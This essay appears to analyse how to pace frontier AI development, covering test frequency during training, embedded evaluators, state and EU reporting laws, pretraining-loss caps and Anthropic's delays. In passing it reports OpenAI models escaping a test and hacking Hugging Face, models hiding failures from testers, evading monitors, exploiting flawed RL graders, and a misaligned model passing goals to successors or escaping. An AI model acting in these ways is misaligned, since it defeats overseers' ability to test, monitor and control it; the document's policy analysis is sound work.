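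The other obstacle to one company pulling away is that its rivals have loops of their own. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and every developer improves by one point a month. The leader's pace doubles when its models become good enough to speed up research. Its rivals reach the same level three months later, and their pace doubles too. The lead has grown from three points to six, but it is still three months. If only the leader sped up, it would be 11 points ahead eight months after its pace doubled.

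Fast followers can keep the leader's lead in time from growing, but its lead in capability can still grow. If gains compound, a constant three-month lead would amount to more points with each generation. Competitors would still match the leader's current model three months later, but by then the leader could have a much stronger one.

Releasing a model helps rivals keep up, because they can use it in their own research or train on its outputs (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but tentatively considers the benefits greater. Learning a leader's research methods can help rivals just as much. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers, which suggests it thinks some of its lead depends on secrecy.

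## Ways to observe steps early or make them smaller

A developer about to take a dangerous step could find out sooner how strong its new model is, take a smaller step, or change how long the model stays inside the company. Some of these measures reduce one danger but increase another. For example, if a company holds back a finished model for three more months of testing, it may catch a failure before customers do, but outsiders fall three months further behind.

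### Tests during training and early internal use

The earliest warning would come from testing snapshots of a model while it trains. How far capability can rise unnoticed depends on how often the developer tests. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds *b* points, and the developer tests each time effective compute has grown by a factor *f*, then

rise between tests = *b* × log<sub>10</sub>(*f*)

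If *b* is between 11 and 14 ECI points, as roughly estimated earlier, a model tested after every fourfold increase would gain about seven or eight points between tests. It could therefore cross a six-point warning zone without being tested inside it. To limit the gain to two points, the developer would have to test after every increase of 1.4 to 1.5 times.

Tests at regular dates would be badly spaced because scores rise fastest early in the run. In the earlier example of a 100-day run with 38 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the new model catches up with the old one on day 3. Ten tests about two points apart would cover the rest of the run, with five of them before day 17 and a month between the last two.

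A raw snapshot looks weaker than a finished model, so to test it fairly, the developer would have to copy it, reduce the learning rate, add some reinforcement learning and then measure the result. This uses chips and staff time, which is a reason to test less often. Testing must also continue after pretraining, because post-training alone can add several points.

Some failures appear only when people start using a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, which was first given to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

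This is how a warning zone is supposed to work, with new failures that OpenAI could still correct. But the method only works if the first failure is correctable. If a step had carried the model past a critical threshold, OpenAI would have first encountered a model it couldn't control during the same limited trial.

Some of OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A developer therefore needs a test environment secure enough for a much stronger model than it expects.

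Earlier testing doesn't make a step smaller unless the developer is willing to stop training or restrict the model when the results are bad. It also doesn't help outsiders unless someone tells them the results.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The first step of his plan was for companies to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that the work has begun and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September, recommends similar steps.

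Embedded evaluators could considerably shorten the delay in outside assessments. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered models that were 113 days old. A company improving at 23 AECI points a year gains about seven points in that time. An evaluator with an employee's access could examine a new model on the day staff get it, or earlier if the access includes training runs.

The public would benefit only if evaluators could publish promptly and without heavy redactions like those in METR's October assessment. The company and its evaluators could agree in advance on a few facts that the evaluators may always publish, such as the date internal use begins and the model's score on a general index. Outsiders can learn little about training methods from a single score, and Anthropic has already published such scores for three unreleased models.

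Evaluators may also have the same blind spots as the staff. If a model hides its failures from everyone who tests it, another team using the same tools may find nothing either. An evaluator who can only observe cannot directly make a step smaller. The company or the law would have to let the evaluator block internal use or stop a training run.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The reports would cover a company's overall risk, so they need not wait for a release. The policy says that California and New York already require published test summaries, safety frameworks and system cards. Amodei's November outline for legislation goes further, with embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on how fast the frontier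 advances.

### Laws on reporting internal models

California's SB 53 takes what GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls a "trust but verify" approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. The aim is to give lawmakers better evidence, because writing rules too early may lock in ineffective policies and waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

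The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Beware delaying public deployment* is the source for most of the thresholds and pre-release duties in the table.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
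| Training compute | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by default |
| Before public release | A report on catastrophic risks, test results and the role of outside evaluators | The same kind of report | Notification, tests, risk reduction and cybersecurity |
| Internal use | Plans for the risks, and regular summaries to a state office | Plans and reporting | Plans and reporting under the code |

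SB 53's pre-release duties in the table apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded company that had built a very strong model but sold almost nothing could fall below that threshold.

The compute thresholds leave a larger gap. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exceed the EU's threshold but reach only half of California's and New York's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were also below the state threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could train a similar model without having to report on it to either state.

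Fixed thresholds also get weaker as training methods improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. After two years, an equally capable model would be below all three thresholds.

A company can also avoid the most detailed requirements by keeping a model internal. The California and New York reports on a new model are due before public release. A company must meet the AI Act's duties to offer a model in the EU, and some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers testing unreleased models. SB 53's summaries of internal risks do cover models above the compute threshold even if they are never released, but a company could cross a narrow warning zone in the three months between summaries. At Anthropic's recent pace, its models would gain only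 about two AECI points between monthly summaries.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident exposed another gap, because SB 53 did not apply to the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, called that a mistake. Constantin reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

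AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. None of these laws directly limits the size of a step. They could make steps smaller if a company slowed down to avoid reporting bad results, but they could also lead a company that disliked reporting to keep a model internal for longer.

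### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods, so measuring it could reveal a model that compute thresholds miss. For this reason, the commentator Tenobrus, whom thezvi quotes, considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the whole field will agree to such limits. Kaplan reads the proposal as one that labs could also adopt individually.

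Suppose the developers set limits at losses of 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70. Each interval of 0.02 is about seven weeks of progress at the rate OpenAI's released models have improved since February 2026. A developer can measure loss throughout a training run, so it could stop on the day the loss reached 0.74, before reinforcement learning had turned the model into a usable assistant. Few other methods can interrupt a step this early. The developer would resume training once it had met the milestone.

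Equal falls in loss don't produce equal gains in capability, as Anthropic's recent models showed. Regulators who spaced limits evenly by loss could therefore allow a small gain in capability at one limit and a dangerously large one at the next.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, list four problems that Pachocki himself names. Loss is hard to compare across developers, a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

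They think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared test set. They also aren't very worried about the missing link to particular dangers or the unknown floor, since these matter mainly for deciding when to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now. They support the proposal but prefer others. thezvi thinks every developer should publish its figures even if outsiders can't compare them between companies, because the change between successive models in a family matters most at first.

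### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes his argument, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, though o3 was more capable. A cap at a loss of 0.89, for instance, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

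If the pattern that Ivanov found in open-weight models also holds for closed ones, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The ECI trend would fall from 14 points a year to about 7, with a range of 5 to 10.5. A developer that kept its eight-month cycle would take steps about half as large, which could land a model in a warning zone it would otherwise have skipped. But Ivanov warns that developers who could make progress only through post-training might behave differently from those in the data.

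Larsen and colleagues are less optimistic about how much a cap would limit progress. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then build smarter successors despite the cap.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate the measure. A limit on loss stops models that predict text too well, so a developer can comply by making its model score worse. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a company could do this at almost no cost by changing how it trains, without weakening the model.

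Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. A small distortion would be harder to notice. If such tokens made up 0.1% of the test text, and training added 30 to the loss on each of them, the average loss would rise by 0.03, about the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model.

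Auditors could inspect the training code and data, or briefly retrain a model to see whether its loss recovers. Larsen and his colleagues think this would catch obvious cheating. Some cases would still require judgment, such as a new tokenizer or a switch from predicting one token at a time to predicting several. Like embedded evaluators, auditors would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets.

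The third objection is that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, simulated settings with tasks and automatic grading. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. For example, a grader might reward a model for finishing a task by getting around a restriction. More reinforcement learning would also make progress harder to see, because a developer's loss curve could stay flat at the limit while its models continued to improve.

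### Unused progress behind a limit

Researchers can also keep improving pretraining methods while a limit is in force, which Lorica gives as the other problem Anthropic sees with a limit. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. If the limit ends, companies can use all of that progress at once, and so can a single company that breaks the limit. Someone could also steal or leak the methods.

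Suppose a cap lasts a year, efficiency grows sixfold in that time, and the developer uses none of the gain. When the cap ends, a training run of the same size would have six times the effective compute, which corresponds to roughly 9 to 11 ECI points. The cap would have kept steps small for a year and then allowed one larger than any that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has taken since late 2024. This is an upper estimate, because the developer would already have used some of the improvements in post-training.

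Larsen and his colleagues point out that a cap that creates an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. Developers could raise the limit gradually, so that the unused progress is spread over several generations. Larsen's group would prefer to add a limit on developing better pretraining algorithms. That would reduce the overhang, but checking it would mean monitoring researchers' experiments and ideas instead of one number.

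Almost any slowdown creates some kind of overhang. A company that moves chips from capabilities research to safety research can move them back. Delaying a model's deployment also creates an overhang, since the company has a stronger model ready to use.

### Kaplan's alternative measures

On November 30, thezvi complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete metric. Four days later, Kaplan proposed tracking three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover reinforcement learning and relate more directly to loss of control. For instance, a model that can evade its monitors could hide the failures that make a warning zone useful.

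Capability and research speedup can only be measured later than loss. By the time a developer can measure a finished model's capability, it has already taken the step, and a limit can only restrict what it does with the model. Research speedup is also hard to measure precisely enough for a limit. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged so widely that, if the limit were a twofold speedup, a developer could use the same data to argue that it was well below the limit or well above it.

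Loss is more useful as an early signal than as the only basis for a limit. A sudden fall in loss could trigger closer testing before post-training begins, and later tests could determine whether staff may use the finished model. A developer would then gain less by making the model's loss look worse, because the model would still have to pass the later tests.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic's recent delay affects timing more directly than the size of a step. In a statement that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.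 Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision.

Six weeks is a substantial delay, he argues, when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It gives Anthropic more time to prepare for the next step but may make that step slightly larger. If the company's researchers keep improving efficiency sixfold a year, six weeks of gains would multiply effective compute by about 1.2. A run of the original size would then produce a model about one ECI point stronger than if it had started in November.

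A reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. That could matter more for the size of the step, because fewer people would be adding to the stock of unused improvements. Post-training could also make the step smaller. Anthropic can keep improving models based on its existing pretraining and put them to use in stages, so the first model from the January run would replace a stronger predecessor. The total improvement would be the same, but spread over more models.

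A delay by one company leaves its competitors free to continue. A competitor could cross a threshold first, or Anthropic could give up its lead and speed up later in response. Amodei wants democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace together, but considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to follow its example.

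### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar. Kaplan suggests that his measures could support this rule, under which the company would wait for a period after training before using an internal model capable of advancing the frontier to develop stronger AI.

The rule is meant to weaken the feedback loop between generations, but a two-week wait is too short to have much effect. Suppose a new model doubles a developer's pace from one point a month to two, and the next generation takes eight months. If the developer uses the model immediately, the next step is 16 points. A 14-day wait reduces it to about 15.5, and a four-month wait would reduce it to 12.

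The wait is more useful as time for testing. It is 14 times as long as the alignment review Anthropic held before Mythos Preview's wide internal use, and it comes before the use that could do the most lasting damage. If staff can use the model for lower-stakes work in the meantime, they may also discover failures like those OpenAI found only in practice. *Beware delaying public deployment* favors using a model in lower-stakes settings before it helps with internal AI research.

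The rule will need a clear definition of research use. Training a successor on the new model's output clearly counts. An engineer who asks the model to fix a data-processing program may also be helping to build the next generation, even if nobody calls that capabilities research.

### Delaying release without delaying development

*Beware delaying public deployment*, published on the AI Futures Project's notes site, argues that delaying public release while continuing development widens the gap between internal and public models and still allows the most dangerous use. A company could use an internal model to automate its research and build a successor. If the first model is misaligned, it can pass its goals on to the successor, and by the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to intervene.

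The table shows how different delays affect the gap. It uses the earlier example of a developer whose staff get a model eight points better every eight months and whose customers get it two months later. Each delay lasts three months and applies to every generation. The step stays at eight points.

| What the developer delays | Months between models | Months staff are ahead | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
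| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Release | 8 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Internal use and release | 8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Release and the next model's training | 11 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Internal use, release and the next model's training | 11 | 2 | 1.5 |

Delaying release alone more than doubles the average gap. Delaying everything, which is close to what the essay recommends, makes the gap smaller than before. The staff still gain eight points at once in every case, so none of these delays prevents a large step. If the company delays internal use, it also has a finished model that nobody is using, which could escape or be stolen.

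A wide gap between internal and released models also gives the public and governments less time to understand what AI can do, leaves a few people with sole use of the strongest systems, and forces outside safety researchers to study weaker models. According to the essay, giving selected researchers, policymakers or businesses access could provide some of the benefits of release, though its guess is that most would be lost.

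The argument for delaying release is strongest when the risk is misuse. A public model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and defenders can use the delay to prepare. For instance, Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws before attackers had access to it. If this policy were permanent, defenders would always have a stronger model than attackers.

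Defenders keep that advantage only until another company releases a comparable model. OpenAI released one 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A delay by one developer may therefore give defenders much less time than the developer intends, though OpenAI's safeguards could still stop some attackers.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and probably makes things worse in the long term. People learn about the risks from regular releases, and more defenders can prepare. A company that holds models back and later releases a much stronger one exposes everyone to a large step in capability. The effects of delay also depend on the field. Attackers may have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but developers can also block dangerous biology requests with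 less harm to defenders.

The essay rates the catastrophic risk from models at Mythos Preview's level as low and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training. That conclusion might not hold for a stronger model. A company could also try never to release a model capable of taking over, but the essay argues that this probably wouldn't work. The model might appear safe in tests, influence the release decision or escape, and competition would put pressure on the company to sell it.

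According to the essay, delaying a release could still be worthwhile if it leads people to accept delays in internal use and development, but advocates should be open about this aim, at least with themselves. Otherwise, the rules could stop at release and only widen the gap between internal and public models. The essay argues that making developers liable for serious harm could have a similar effect. A company might withhold models from the public to avoid lawsuits but keep using them internally, where they are less likely to harm outsiders directly.

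Publishing test results early would partly ease the conflict between preventing misuse and avoiding secrecy. If a company announced an internal model's scores and known failures when staff began using it, outsiders would know that a step had occurred, and attackers would not get the model. Outsiders would still lack hands-on experience with it, and rivals would learn how far ahead the company was.

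The essay proposes that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them to build successors, which would reverse the usual order. The 14-day wait could achieve this only if Anthropic released the model within two weeks. If the lag were as long as Mythos Preview's, Anthropic would have to wait more than three months before using the model for research.
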